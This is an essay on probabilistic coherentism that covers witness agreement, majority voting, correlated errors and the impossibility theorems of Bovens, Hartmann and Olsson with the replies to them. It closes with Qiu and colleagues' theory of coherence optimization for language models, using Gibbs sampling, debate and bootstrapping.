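P(right | they agree) = (k − 1)p² / ((k − 1)p² + (1 − p)²)

With p still at 0.3, the result is 0.62 for ten possible answers and 0.95 for a hundred. (Van Cleve's chapter gives 0.86 for the second case, which is an arithmetic error.) The reason for the increase is Lewis's point about the marbles. The witnesses are no more accurate than before, but their errors are now spread over more wrong answers. With a hundred possible answers, each witness gives any particular wrong answer 0.7% of the time, so a witness is 42 times as likely to give an answer if it is true as if it is false.

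Van Cleve accepts BonJour's point that agreement can strengthen a report even if the report alone is not more likely to be true than false. The report only has to be more reliable than random guessing, which is right one time in k. Agreement among liars who do worse than random guessing makes a story less probable, and agreement among witnesses who do exactly as well leaves its probability unchanged. Each witness therefore still needs some credibility, although it can be very small.

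The assumption that errors scatter evenly is essential. If each witness answers the ten-answer question correctly 30% of the time, and half of each witness's errors fall on one popular misconception, then each gives the misconception 35% of the time. When two witnesses agree, they are right in only 40% of cases and share the misconception in 54%. Someone who didn't know about the misconception would have put their chance of being right at 62%.

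### When nobody knows how reliable the witnesses are

So far we have treated p and q as known, but in practice people often use agreement to decide whether to trust the witnesses at all. Bovens and Olsson (2000), in *Coherentism, reliability and Bayesian networks*, distinguish several meanings of "dubious" sources. We might know that the sources are no better than chance, know that they are better than chance but imperfect, or not know whether they are reliable. In the last case, learning whether one source is reliable may or may not tell us something about the others. They show that the coherentist's claim holds on some of these meanings and fails on others.

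Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, uses a model of unknown reliability that Bovens and colleagues devised in 2002 to improve on one of his own. Each witness is either fully reliable, with probability s, or completely unreliable. A reliable witness asserts A exactly when it is true. An unreliable one asserts A with probability h, the same as its prior. Schubert and Olsson justify this last assumption with a police line-up in which every suspect is equally likely to be guilty and an unreliable witness points at random. After two witnesses have picked out the same suspect, the probability that he is guilty is

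(h + s(1 − h))² / (h + s²(1 − h))

The next table sets s at 0.2, so four witnesses in five are only guessing, and varies the size of the line-up.

| Suspects | Guilty, after one accusation | Guilty, after two | First witness reliable, after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A single accusation is no evidence of whether the accuser is reliable. With a hundred suspects, a reliable witness and a guesser each have a one in a hundred chance of naming any given suspect, so the probability that the witness is reliable stays at its starting value of 0.2. A matching accusation from a second witness raises it to 0.84, because guessers would almost certainly have named different people.

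The second column of probabilities first falls and then rises as the accusation becomes less likely in advance. Olsson gives the turning point as h = s/(1 + s), which is one in six here. Below that point, two witnesses who agree on a less likely claim deserve more confidence than two who agree on a more likely one. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in their chapter *Testimony* (2003).

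The effect depends on how unreliable witnesses behave. In the line-up, an improbable claim is also one that guessers seldom make. If p and q stay at 0.6 and 0.4 whatever the claim, two reports raise a prior of 0.01 only to 0.02. Olsson mentions two witnesses who blame a dog's death on witchcraft. They agree completely, but the explanation was so improbable to start with that it remains improbable. Where superstition is common, people also blame witchcraft when none was involved. Agreement on an improbable answer is therefore stronger evidence only if people who are wrong would seldom give that answer.

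The line-up model assumes that each witness's reliability is independent of the other's. Suppose instead that both witnesses stood in the same place, so that either both had a good view or both are guessing. With a hundred suspects and the same 0.2 chance of reliability, two matching accusations now raise the probability of guilt to 0.96 instead of 0.87. Schubert and Olsson (2013) proved in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* that, in this situation, a higher Shogenji ratio always means a higher probability that the witnesses are reliable. Reliable witnesses assert only what is true, so the probability that they make a given set of reports is the claims' joint probability, while for guessing witnesses it is the product of the claims' separate probabilities. Shogenji's ratio is the first probability divided by the second, which is exactly the factor by which the reports multiply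 the odds that the witnesses are reliable. For two identical accusations in a line-up of a hundred, the ratio is 100, so the odds on reliability go from 1:4 to 25:1.

But this calculation assumes that unreliable witnesses guess independently. If bad light made the same innocent man look guilty to both, they would agree whether or not they were reliable. Their agreement would then leave the probability that they are reliable at 0.2 and the probability of guilt at 0.21, as after a single accusation. Agreement is stronger evidence when sources share competence and weaker when they share errors. For repeated samples from one language model, the balance between these effects has to be measured.

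### Huemer's change of mind

Witnesses who share a good or bad view are not conditionally independent. If the accused is guilty, one correct accusation suggests that the view was good, which makes a second more likely. Yet their agreement is stronger evidence than that of conditionally independent witnesses. Conditional independence is therefore more than the argument from agreement needs, and Huemer came to reject it as a reading of what coherentists mean. Huemer (2007), in *Weak bayesian coherentism*, derived a more general condition, which he developed in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011). Writing E₁ and E₂ for the two witnesses' assertions of A, the condition is

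P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not A)

Given that the first witness has asserted A, the second must be more likely to agree if A is true than if A is false. Witnesses can meet this condition even if neither is credible alone. For example, suppose A has a prior probability of 0.5 and the reports follow this pattern.

| | Probability if A is true | Probability if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Both assert A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
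| Only the first does | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Only the second does | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Neither does | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each witness asserts A half the time whether or not it is true, so a single report gives no evidence about A. But the two witnesses both assert A three times as often when it is true as when it is false, so hearing both reports raises its probability to 0.75. These witnesses satisfy Lewis's notion of independence, which requires only that one report not make another more likely if the hypothesis is false. Lewis's insistence on initial credibility is therefore provably right under conditional independence, but not under the weaker condition he stated.

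Huemer noticed that A's probability also rises to 0.75 if neither witness asserts it, as the last row of the table shows. This always happens when single reports are worthless but two together support A. Each witness then asserts A equally often whether it is true or false, so if both are more likely to assert A when it is true, both must also be more likely, by the same amount, to stay silent when it is true. This is awkward for coherentists, who would not want two people's silence about a crime to count as evidence that it happened.

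Huemer's solution was to redefine what it means for a report to be worthless alone. He proposed that an assertion of A should leave its probability unchanged if the *other witness doesn't join in*. Coherentists can then avoid the problem with silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a critic could call the defence incomplete, since Huemer showed only that his conditions are compatible with justification by coherence and not that they imply it. In fact they do imply it:

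P(A | E₁, E₂) > P(A | E₁) > P(A | E₁, not E₂) = P(A)

The same chain also shows a drawback of the solution. Its middle term, the probability of A once the first witness has asserted it but before anyone knows what the second will say, is higher than the prior. Each report is therefore credible on its own in the ordinary sense, and Lewis could accept everything in Huemer's revised account. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible, though he no longer thinks probability theory refutes it.

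Others have looked for different gaps in the 1997 argument. William Roche suggested that BonJour meant only that a single report leaves its content no more likely true than false. On that reading, a report could still raise a probability from 0.01 to 0.5, which is a lot of credibility by the usual definition. Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the proof doesn't apply when testimonies also agree on incidental details. For example, two accounts of a robbery might name the same robber and both mention a torn glove. Neither reply helps when sources agree only on a single answer, which is the kind of agreement a majority vote measures.

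### Majority votes and correlated errors

Witnesses who answer separately seldom all agree, and the usual approach is to follow the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result on majority voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability, and their votes are independent given the correct answer. If each is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. With voters who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time for three voters, 75% for eleven and 98% for 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows, and the majority in a group of 101 is right just 2% of the time.

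These figures are averages over all the votes a group might hold. The margin of a particular vote is more informative. When voters are equally accurate on true and false claims, each vote against a claim cancels one vote in favour. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a 33–32 result has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as one person's vote. A 40–25 result has a ratio of 1.5 to the fifteenth power, or about 440.

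Both calculations depend on independence. Suppose that any two votes have a correlation of r once the truth is fixed, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The average of n such votes varies as much from one occasion to another as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. With 64 votes and r = 0.3, this comes to 3.2. Adding voters hardly helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/r, which is 3.3 here even for a million votes.

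This "effective number" measures how noisy the average vote is, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. For example, two groups can each have 65 voters who are right 60% of the time overall, with a correlation of about 0.3 between voters. In the first group, everyone copies one member on a random 30% of questions and votes independently on the rest. Its majority is right about 95% of the time when members vote independently and 60% when they copy, or close to 85% overall. In the second group, members always vote independently, but half of the questions are easy, with each voter right 87% of the time, and half are misleading, with each voter right only 33% of the time. Its majority gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so it is right about half the time, less often than a single voter.

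So a correlation between errors doesn't by itself show whether voting will help. That depends partly on how many questions the typical voter is more likely to get wrong than right, because adding voters on those questions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Witnesses who coordinate

Lewis required independence to exclude witnesses who confer. Otherwise, he wrote, unreliable reporters would serve the truth if they got together and "fudged their stories into agreement". Suppose five people decide to accuse John whether or not he is guilty. Their agreement is equally likely in either case, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a prior of 0.10 stays at 0.10. Five witnesses of whom four copy the first provide stronger evidence, because the first witness's report depended on the facts.

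Some coordination does preserve evidence. Suppose three witnesses, each right 60% of the time, compare notes before the trial and all adopt the majority view. They will jointly accuse John with probability 0.648 if he is guilty and 0.352 if he is innocent, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Their accusation raises the probability of his guilt from a prior of 0.10 to 0.17, compared with 0.14 for one witness and 0.27 for three who agree without conferring. All of this evidence comes from their earlier vote. Their unanimity in court adds none, and it hides whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. Training a language model to repeat its own majority answer can likewise preserve the evidence in the vote while hiding the margin.

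Even a small chance of collusion limits what agreement can show. In the earlier example of independent witnesses, p was 0.6, q was 0.4 and the prior was 0.10. If there is also a 10% chance that the witnesses fixed the accusation in advance, regardless of the truth, five matching reports raise the probability of guilt to 0.15 instead of 0.46. The probability peaks at 0.17 with three witnesses and is back to 0.10 with ten. Ten witnesses who had not colluded would all accuse a guilty man only six times in a thousand, so when ten do agree, collusion is by far the more likely explanation.

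## Proofs that no measure of coherence tracks truth in general, and the replies

Two theorems show that no informative measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is always more likely to be true. This holds even when the sources are partly reliable, equally good and independent, meaning that none has copied from or colluded with another.

### Bovens and Hartmann's theorem

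Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider n sources that each report a different proposition. Each source makes its report with probability p if the proposition is true and q if it is false, where p is greater than q, and nothing else affects what it reports. If exactly i of the propositions are false, the chance that all n reports come in anyway is pⁿ⁻ⁱqⁱ. Let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i propositions are false, and let x stand for q/p. Bayes' rule then gives

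P(all true | all n reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

The likelihood ratio of each report is 1/x, so the sources are good when x is small and nearly worthless when x is near 1. Here are two sets of three propositions, with the prior probability of each number of falsehoods and the resulting probability that all three are true.

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, x = 0.1 | All true, x = 0.2 | All true, x = 0.5 |
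|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Set 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Set 2 is more likely than set 1 to be true if the sources are good, but less likely if they are poor. The order reverses at exactly x = 0.2, because the denominator for set 1 minus the denominator for set 2 is 0.5x(1 − x)(0.2 − x). Good sources would hardly ever report two or three falsehoods, so the main risk is that just one proposition is false, which is more likely in set 1. Poor sources could easily report two falsehoods, and set 2 has a 70% prior chance of containing two.

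A set's coherence depends on how its propositions are related, not on who reports them, so it doesn't change with x. Set 1 is less probable than set 2 when x is 0.1 and more probable when x is 0.5, so whichever set is more coherent, it is the less probable one in one of these cases. This argument doesn't depend on any definition of coherence, but it also shows an error in the two best-known formulas. If the propositions within each set are equally probable, Shogenji's ratio is 2.2 for set 1 and 0.69 for set 2, and the overlap is 0.11 for set 1 and 0.05 for set 2. Both formulas therefore rank set 1 as more coherent, though it is less probable than set 2 whenever the sources have a likelihood ratio above 5.

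Both sets have the same joint prior, the probability before any reports that everything in the set is true. Bovens and Hartmann chose them that way to block an objection to their simpler example, which compares two pairs of propositions with weights of (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.10, 0.80). When x is 0.1, the first pair has a posterior of 0.74 and the second 0.85. When x is 0.5, the posteriors are 0.35 and 0.29. A critic could attribute this reversal to the first pair's joint prior, which is twice the second's.

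The critic would have a point about pairs. If two pairs have equal joint priors, the one with the smaller chance of exactly one falsehood is more probable however reliable the sources are, and overlap always ranks it higher. Shogenji's ratio can rank it lower when the propositions in a pair differ in probability, although Bovens and Hartmann say that all existing measures rank it higher. Suppose the propositions in one pair have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.10, those in another have probabilities of 0.20 each, and each pair has a joint probability of 0.10. Shogenji's ratio is 2.9 for the first pair and only 2.5 for the second, yet the second is more probable at every level of reliability.

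With three or more propositions, the flip can occur even when the joint priors are equal, and it doesn't require carefully chosen numbers. For sets of four or more, Bovens and Hartmann start with any aₖ above zero, where k is from 2 to n − 2. They subtract a small amount 3d from aₖ, then add d to aₖ₋₁ and 2d to aₖ₊₁. The new set has the same joint prior as the old one, but it is less probable when x is below ½ and more probable when x is above ½.

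### Olsson's theorem

Olsson proved a separate result for the case that C. I. Lewis started from, in which two witnesses assert the same thing and nobody knows how reliable they are. In his model, the police line-up described earlier, each witness is reliable with probability s and otherwise guesses, and what they assert has prior probability h. The two reports have identical contents, so a measure that uses just the probabilities of the contents can depend only on h.

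| | 10 suspects | 100 suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Shogenji's ratio | 10 | 100 |
| Overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of guilt if s = 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of guilt if s = 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

When a fifth of witnesses are reliable, agreement on one suspect from a line-up of a hundred is more convincing than agreement on one from a line-up of ten. When only one witness in a hundred is reliable, agreement on a suspect from the larger line-up is less convincing. Shogenji's ratio gives a higher score to agreement in the larger line-up in both cases, so it gets the second case wrong. A measure that gives a higher score to agreement in the smaller line-up would get the first case wrong.

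The general proof uses the turning point mentioned earlier, h = s/(1 + s), where the posterior stops falling and starts to rise. Depending on s, this point can lie anywhere between 0 and ½. Suppose a measure gives different scores to two priors below ½. If the lower prior scores higher, a small enough s puts the turning point below both priors, so the higher prior has the higher posterior. If the higher prior scores higher, a large enough s puts the turning point above both, so the lower prior has the higher posterior. A measure that tracks truth for every s must therefore give all priors below ½ the same score.

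Claims with priors of ½ or more must get that score too. If such a claim had a higher score, a sufficiently improbable claim would still have a higher posterior, because the posterior approaches 1 as h approaches 0. If it had a lower score, a small enough s would bring the posterior at the turning point close to zero, and the claim with the lower score would be more probable. So a measure can satisfy the guarantee here only by giving all cases of full agreement the same score. Olsson calls such a measure uninformative. Overlap is an example, since it is always 1 for identical reports. If forty samples from a language model all gave the same answer, their overlap would be 1 whatever the answer was.

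The two theorems are logically unrelated. Bovens and Hartmann treat the sources' reliability as known and compare sets whose members differ in content, while Olsson treats it as uncertain and considers identical reports. Bovens and Hartmann also take "other things being equal" to cover the joint prior. Olsson doesn't, because he thinks the joint prior can't be separated from coherence. In his scenario the joint prior is h, so holding it equal would leave nothing to compare.

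Olsson doubts that coherentists could escape these proofs by defining coherence in terms of explanation instead of probability. His example is Paul Thagard's theory, which treats coherence as a problem of satisfying constraints. Two propositions that explain each other should be accepted together or rejected together, and if two conflict, one should be accepted and the other rejected. The most coherent division into accepted and rejected propositions is the one that satisfies the most constraints. But accepting every rejected proposition and rejecting every accepted one satisfies exactly the same constraints. Choosing between a division and its opposite therefore requires something besides these constraints, such as a preference for accepting observations.

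### Ties and partial rankings

Bovens and Hartmann present their result as a conflict between four assumptions, and compare it to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The assumptions are that coherence depends only on probabilities, that it is a property of whole sets of claims, that we can rank any two sets by their coherence, and that a more coherent set is more probable, other things being equal. They consider the ranking assumption the weakest.

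Olsson spotted a less drastic way out. A measure could give the same score to any two sets whose order flips, so that it never ranks the less probable set higher. Meijs and Douven (2006) make the same point in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*. They argue that coherentists are committed only to the claim that more coherent sets are more probable, not to the claim that equally coherent sets are equally probable.

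A measure that avoids the theorem by means of ties would have to give the same score to nearly all sets of three propositions with the same joint prior. For example, a third set with weights (0.05, 0.35, 0.10, 0.50) has a posterior of 0.58 when x is 0.1 and 0.16 when x is 0.5, so its order relative to set 2 also flips, and these two must tie. Since set 2 already ties with set 1, the third set must have the same score as set 1, although set 1 is more probable at every level of reliability. Similar chains of ties connect all the sets between two extremes. At one extreme are sets whose members can only be all true or all false, and at the other are sets in which exactly one member is false whenever they are not all true.

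Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2004), where their theorem first appeared, instead constructs a partial ordering, which leaves some sets unranked. If set A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C, but A can be ranked against C even when neither is ranked against B. Among sets of the same size and joint prior, the ordering puts one set above another only if the first is at least as probable as the second at every level of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann argue that some sets are intuitively impossible to compare anyway, for instance when their members support each other in some respects and conflict in others.

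But the ordering also fails to rank sets that seem easy to compare. Meijs and Douven contrast three unrelated claims, that a chair is brown, that electrons are negatively charged and that today is Thursday, with three claims about a bird, that it is black, that it is a crow and that it has a lifelong mate. The bird claims are plainly more coherent, because they support each other. For illustration, suppose that each unrelated claim has a probability of 0.4, so that all three are true with probability 0.064. Suppose also that the bird claims have the same joint prior, with a 0.36 chance that exactly one is false and a 0.576 chance that all three are. When x is 0.5, the bird claims are slightly more probable, at 0.20 against 0.19. When x is 0.1, the unrelated claims are more probable, at 0.66 against 0.64. Because the more probable set changes with x, the ordering cannot rank the two.

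Hartmann and Bovens (2005), in *Why There Cannot be a Single Probabilistic Measure of Coherence*, propose replacing the single number with several components. This fits the arithmetic, since the posterior depends on the whole list of weights. But it means that one can no longer calculate a single degree of coherence for a set and infer from it how much to trust the set. A training method that maximizes coherence also needs a single number to maximize.

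### Holding more things equal

Most other replies reinterpret "other things being equal". Meijs and Douven suggest holding the prior probability of each individual claim equal and letting the joint prior vary. Coherence would then be what makes one set more probable than another whose claims have the same individual priors. This works for pairs, because when the individual priors are fixed, a higher joint prior raises Shogenji's ratio, overlap, and the posterior at every level of reliability.

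Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample with larger sets, but didn't claim to have proved that none exists. Three claims are enough for a counterexample. Each claim has a prior of 0.30 in the first two rows of this table and 0.35 in the last two.

| | Weights, from none false to all false | All true, x = 0.1 | All true, x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 4 | 0.10, 0.30, 0, 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Set 5 | 0.05, 0.06, 0.63, 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
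| Set 6 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.50, 0.05, 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Set 7 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Set 4 is more coherent than set 5 by any ordinary standard. Its ratio is 3.7 and its overlap is 0.25, compared with 1.9 and 0.07 for set 5. Any two claims in set 4 are both true with probability 0.20, compared with 0.09 if they were independent. For two claims in set 5, the probability is 0.07. Yet set 5 is more likely to be true if the sources have a likelihood ratio of 10.

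Huemer replies in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* by holding both the joint prior and the individual priors equal. A claim's individual prior doesn't come from its coherence with the rest of the set, so it seems fair to count it among the "other things" held equal. Huemer says that the theorem can then no longer be proved. This is true for three claims, because the two denominators differ by a multiple of x(1 − x)², which never changes sign, but it is false for four. Sets 6 and 7 have the same reliability, joint prior and individual priors, and their order still flips at x = 0.2. Also holding the probability of every pair of claims equal prevents the flip for four claims, but not always for five. Each extra condition prevents the flip in sets one claim larger, which is little help when a data set has hundreds or thousands of labels.

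Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, found conditions under which the guarantee does hold for sets of any size. He keeps the assumption of independent sources and holds three things equal: their reliability, the product of the individual priors, and the prior probability of receiving all the reports. Bayes' rule says that

P(all true | reports) = P(all true) × P(reports | all true) / P(reports)

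The last two terms are now the same for both sets, so the posterior is proportional to the joint prior. Shogenji's ratio is also proportional to the joint prior, because its denominator is fixed. The set with the higher ratio therefore has the higher posterior.

The proof is sound, but its conditions exclude most of the comparisons that anyone would want to make. Sets 4 and 5 never meet them, because getting all three reports from partly reliable sources is always more probable for set 4 than for set 5. Sets 1 and 2 could meet the condition on reports only at x = 0.2, the one point at which they are equally probable. And anyone who knows the probability of the reports, the sources' reliability and the joint prior can calculate the posterior from Bayes' rule without measuring coherence. Schupbach argues that Bovens and Hartmann have to defend their conditions, since different measures suggest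 different ones, but he doesn't argue that his own are right. Shogenji's ratio, for instance, could never differ between two sets if both the joint prior and the product of the individual priors had to be the same.

Meijs and Douven also suggest defining reliability differently, for example as p alone. But two sources with p = 0.8 could have q = 0.08 and q = 0.4, which makes x 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. Set 2 is more probable than set 1 when x is 0.1, but less probable when x is 0.5. Calling the two sources equally reliable doesn't change either posterior. Meijs found a definition that prevents this reversal when joint priors are equal, but he and Douven grant that this doesn't make it a satisfactory account of reliability.

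One of Huemer's two further replies is to reject conditional independence, as he did in answering his own earlier objection to coherentism. This may save the claim that coherence sometimes adds support when single reports provide none. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston 2021) also disputes what such theorems imply about whether reports need credibility of their own. But a guarantee that coherence tracks truth for all sets of reports must also cover conditionally independent witnesses, whose agreement coherentists usually cite.

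His other reply is that coherence may depend on more than the contents of the reports. Two witnesses who each assert A seem to cohere in a way that one witness who says A twice does not. This is a fair point about the word "coherence", but the theorem already assumes separate, independent witnesses in every set. To prevent the flips, coherence would have to vary with how reliable the witnesses are. Olsson objects that such a notion would be of little use against a sceptic, who asks what to believe when the witnesses' reliability is unknown.

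Meijs and Douven also considered dropping the reports and returning to bare propositions. As we saw earlier, Shogenji's ratio always rises and falls with the joint probability if the product of the individual probabilities is fixed. Meijs and Douven show that this fails for five measures that average over parts of a set, including Fitelson's. In their example, two of three claims are nearly always true together, but the third is nearly always false when they are true. All five measures score this set higher than a set of almost independent claims, but its joint probability is lower (0.0004 against 0.001). In the average, the close fit between the two claims outweighs their conflict with the third, although a single conflict is enough to make the whole set improbable.

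### Coherence as a sign of reliable sources

Coherence might still help us judge the sources, even if it is an uncertain guide to what they report. Schubert and Olsson's proof, described earlier, covers witnesses who are either all reliable or all guessing. For two witnesses, the result also holds if their reliability is independent. Let c be Shogenji's ratio for the two reports. Two reliable witnesses are c times as likely to make these reports as any pair that includes a guesser. If each witness has a prior probability s of being reliable, then

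P(both reliable | reports) = s²c / (s²c + 1 − s²)

This always rises with c. If s is 0.2, a ratio of 10 raises the probability that both are reliable from 0.04 to 0.29.

With a third witness, the guarantee no longer holds. If one of the three is guessing, the probability of the reports depends on how well the other two claims fit together, so the ratio for the whole set is no longer enough. For example, if s is 0.2, reports of the claims in set 4 raise the probability that a given witness is reliable to 0.26, while reports of the claims in set 5 leave it at about 0.20. If s is 0.9, the figures are 0.94 for set 4 and 0.95 for set 5, so set 5, the less coherent set, is slightly better evidence of reliability. Schubert proved in 2012 that no coherence measure is a sign of reliability in general.

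The reversal in this example is small, and it occurs when the witnesses are already trustworthy. When most of them were probably guessing, the more coherent set was clearly the better sign of reliability. One exception is enough to prove an impossibility theorem, so the theorem doesn't show how often coherence misleads or by how much.

### Coherence as a rule of thumb

Some philosophers have therefore asked whether more coherent sets are true more often, even if they are not always more probable. Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, defined a degree of truth-conduciveness to compare how useful different measures are to someone who only partly knows the probabilities. According to Hartmann and Trpin, this line of work uses computer simulations to test whether higher coherence goes with higher probability on average. Angere found that all the measures he compared were about equally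 good when very little was known, and that they differed more as knowledge increased. One of them was the set's prior probability, so the coherence formulas had little advantage over it when little was known.

Hartmann and Trpin tested whether coherence can separate sets of claims that are entirely true from sets that contain a falsehood, which is closer to what a user of coherence wants to know. Each of their simulations assigns random probabilities to between 5 and 100 possible worlds. Each claim is defined by the worlds in which it is true, which are selected at random. The program generates between two and seven claims, and for each claim a piece of evidence that makes it more probable. It then picks the actual world at random from those in which all the evidence is true. The set counts as true if every claim holds in that world. The program also keeps the joint prior fixed, at values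 from 0.1 to 0.9, so a measure can't succeed just by favouring sets that were more probable from the start.

Hartmann and Trpin scored each measure by the probability that a randomly chosen true set gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. Averaged over all set sizes and priors, the four measures, all based on overlap, scored between roughly 0.56 and 0.72. For sets of two to four claims, the differences between them were not statistically significant. For larger sets, Hartmann and Trpin's own measure, described earlier, and a much more laborious one that averages over parts of the set did clearly better than the other two.

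Hartmann and Trpin conclude that coherence is probably our best available guide to truth when more direct evidence is lacking. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because they didn't compare coherence with other indirect guides and because each claim in the simulations has a true piece of evidence in its favour. They required this evidence because a fairy tale can be highly coherent without any connection to reality. The claims are also random, so false ones have no common cause. The simulations therefore don't measure how well coherence works when a popular misconception makes many false claims fit together.

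The last proposal from Meijs and Douven treats the connection between coherence and truth as explicitly empirical. People often find it easier to judge whether claims fit together than to say how probable they are, and these judgments may influence the probabilities they assign. Some combinations of claims will seem more probable to a person once they have thought about how well the claims fit together. On this proposal, coherence is truth-conducive for that person, in a given subject, if these combinations turn out true more often than the rest. Meijs and Douven leave open whether anyone meets this standard. They think reasoning alone cannot settle this, and they see no obvious way to investigate it empirically. With a language model, researchers can test it directly by recording the model's answers before and after a search for coherence and checking both against gold labels.

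## Learning theory: why the most coherent answers of a pretrained model can be accurate

The proofs discussed so far apply to judgments from any source, whereas Qiu and colleagues offer a theory specific to pretrained language models. They argue that the pretraining text already supplies the supervision, and that searching for coherent answers applies it to new questions. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) similarly accept in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-improvement can't create information the model lacks.

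### Coherence as description length

Call a choice of one answer to every question in a collection an answer set. Qiu and colleagues' coherence, the logarithm of an answer set's joint probability, can be written as a sum:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Their example has two questions: which sauce someone puts on burgers and which sauce they dip fries in. The model gives the possible pairs of answers these probabilities.

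| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise with fries | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup with fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Another sauce with fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayonnaise for both foods has a coherence of log₂ 0.30, or −1.74, while mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries has −2.51. Mayonnaise for both is therefore the most coherent answer set, even though mustard is more likely for burgers and ketchup is more likely for fries. Each has a probability of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for mayonnaise.

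Coherence with its sign flipped is a description length. An efficient code uses short codewords for probable messages, and the ideal length for a message of probability P is −log₂ P bits. An answer set with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. The most coherent answer set is thus the one that someone with access to the model could write down in the fewest bits. If a thousand answers follow a pattern that the model recognizes, most of the answers after the first few add almost nothing to the length.

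The definition assumes that the order of the questions makes no difference. That is true of any coherent probabilities, but only roughly true of a language model with the earlier answers in its prompt. Qiu and colleagues leave open how large the error is.

### Searching for coherent answers

Scoring every answer set is impossible, because even 100 questions with four options each have about 10⁶⁰ possible sets. Qiu and colleagues instead use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. It starts from any answer set, picks a question at random, discards its answer, and has the model answer it again with all the other questions and their current answers in the prompt. After many repetitions, the sampler visits each set in proportion to its joint probability. Raising the model's probabilities to a power β above 1 before each draw favours the most coherent sets. In the sauce example, mayonnaise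 for both has a 30% share when β is 1 and 68% when β is 4.

This works only if the sampler can reach every set. In the table above, a sampler that starts from mustard and ketchup never reaches mayonnaise, because it changes one sauce at a time and mayonnaise never appears with another sauce. Suppose each of the four pairs that combine mayonnaise with another sauce had a probability of 0.01, taken from the four pairs without mayonnaise. When β is 1, one draw in 34 would then change a sauce to mayonnaise. When β is 4, only about one in 150,000 would. A higher β therefore makes the target distribution more concentrated but can make the sampler very slow to reach it. Qiu and colleagues also warn of this and recommend a moderate β.

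Qiu and colleagues connect three existing methods to this procedure. One is debate, in which copies of a model argue for and against a claim. They call debate an exact instance of coherence optimization, because each reply is a Gibbs step if the two questions are "Why is the claim correct?" and "Why is it incorrect?" This is right if the debaters take turns. But in the procedure they write down, both debaters speak at once, each replying to the other's previous argument, and in the long run their simultaneous replies become statistically independent. In the sauce example, simultaneous updating would produce mayonnaise for both only about 9% of the time when β is 1, and would combine mayonnaise with another sauce about 42% of the time, however rare such pairs are. Even if the debaters take turns, the procedure yields two well-matched arguments but has no judge to decide between them.

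Another method is bootstrapping, in which a model answers questions in sequence with its earlier answers in the prompt. When β is 1, this is the same as drawing an answer set at random from the joint distribution, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the match stays close when β is near 1. But a random draw makes coherent sets no more likely than the model's ordinary probabilities already do, so the result covers bootstrapping only where it does little or no optimizing.

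The third is mutual predictability, the score that Wen and colleagues maximize in their Internal Coherence Maximization. It measures how well each answer can be predicted from all the others, whereas coherence uses only the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues expect the two scores to favour similar answers when there are many weakly related questions. The scores can rank answers very differently when the answers determine one another. Suppose mayonnaise for both had a probability of just 0.01 and the four pairs without mayonnaise shared the rest equally. Either mayonnaise answer would still make the other certain, so the pair would have the highest possible mutual predictability, 0, compared with −2 for mustard and ketchup. But its coherence would be only −6.6, compared with −2.0 for mustard and ketchup.

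### The most probable set and the most accurate set

Maximizing joint probability maximizes the chance that every answer is right, whereas Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the share of answers that are right. The sauce example shows the difference, if we assume that the model's probabilities are correct.

| Guess | Both right | One right | Neither right | Expected number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
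| Mayonnaise for both | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Mustard and ketchup | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.475 | 0.7 |

The more coherent guess is more likely to be entirely right but gets fewer answers right on average.

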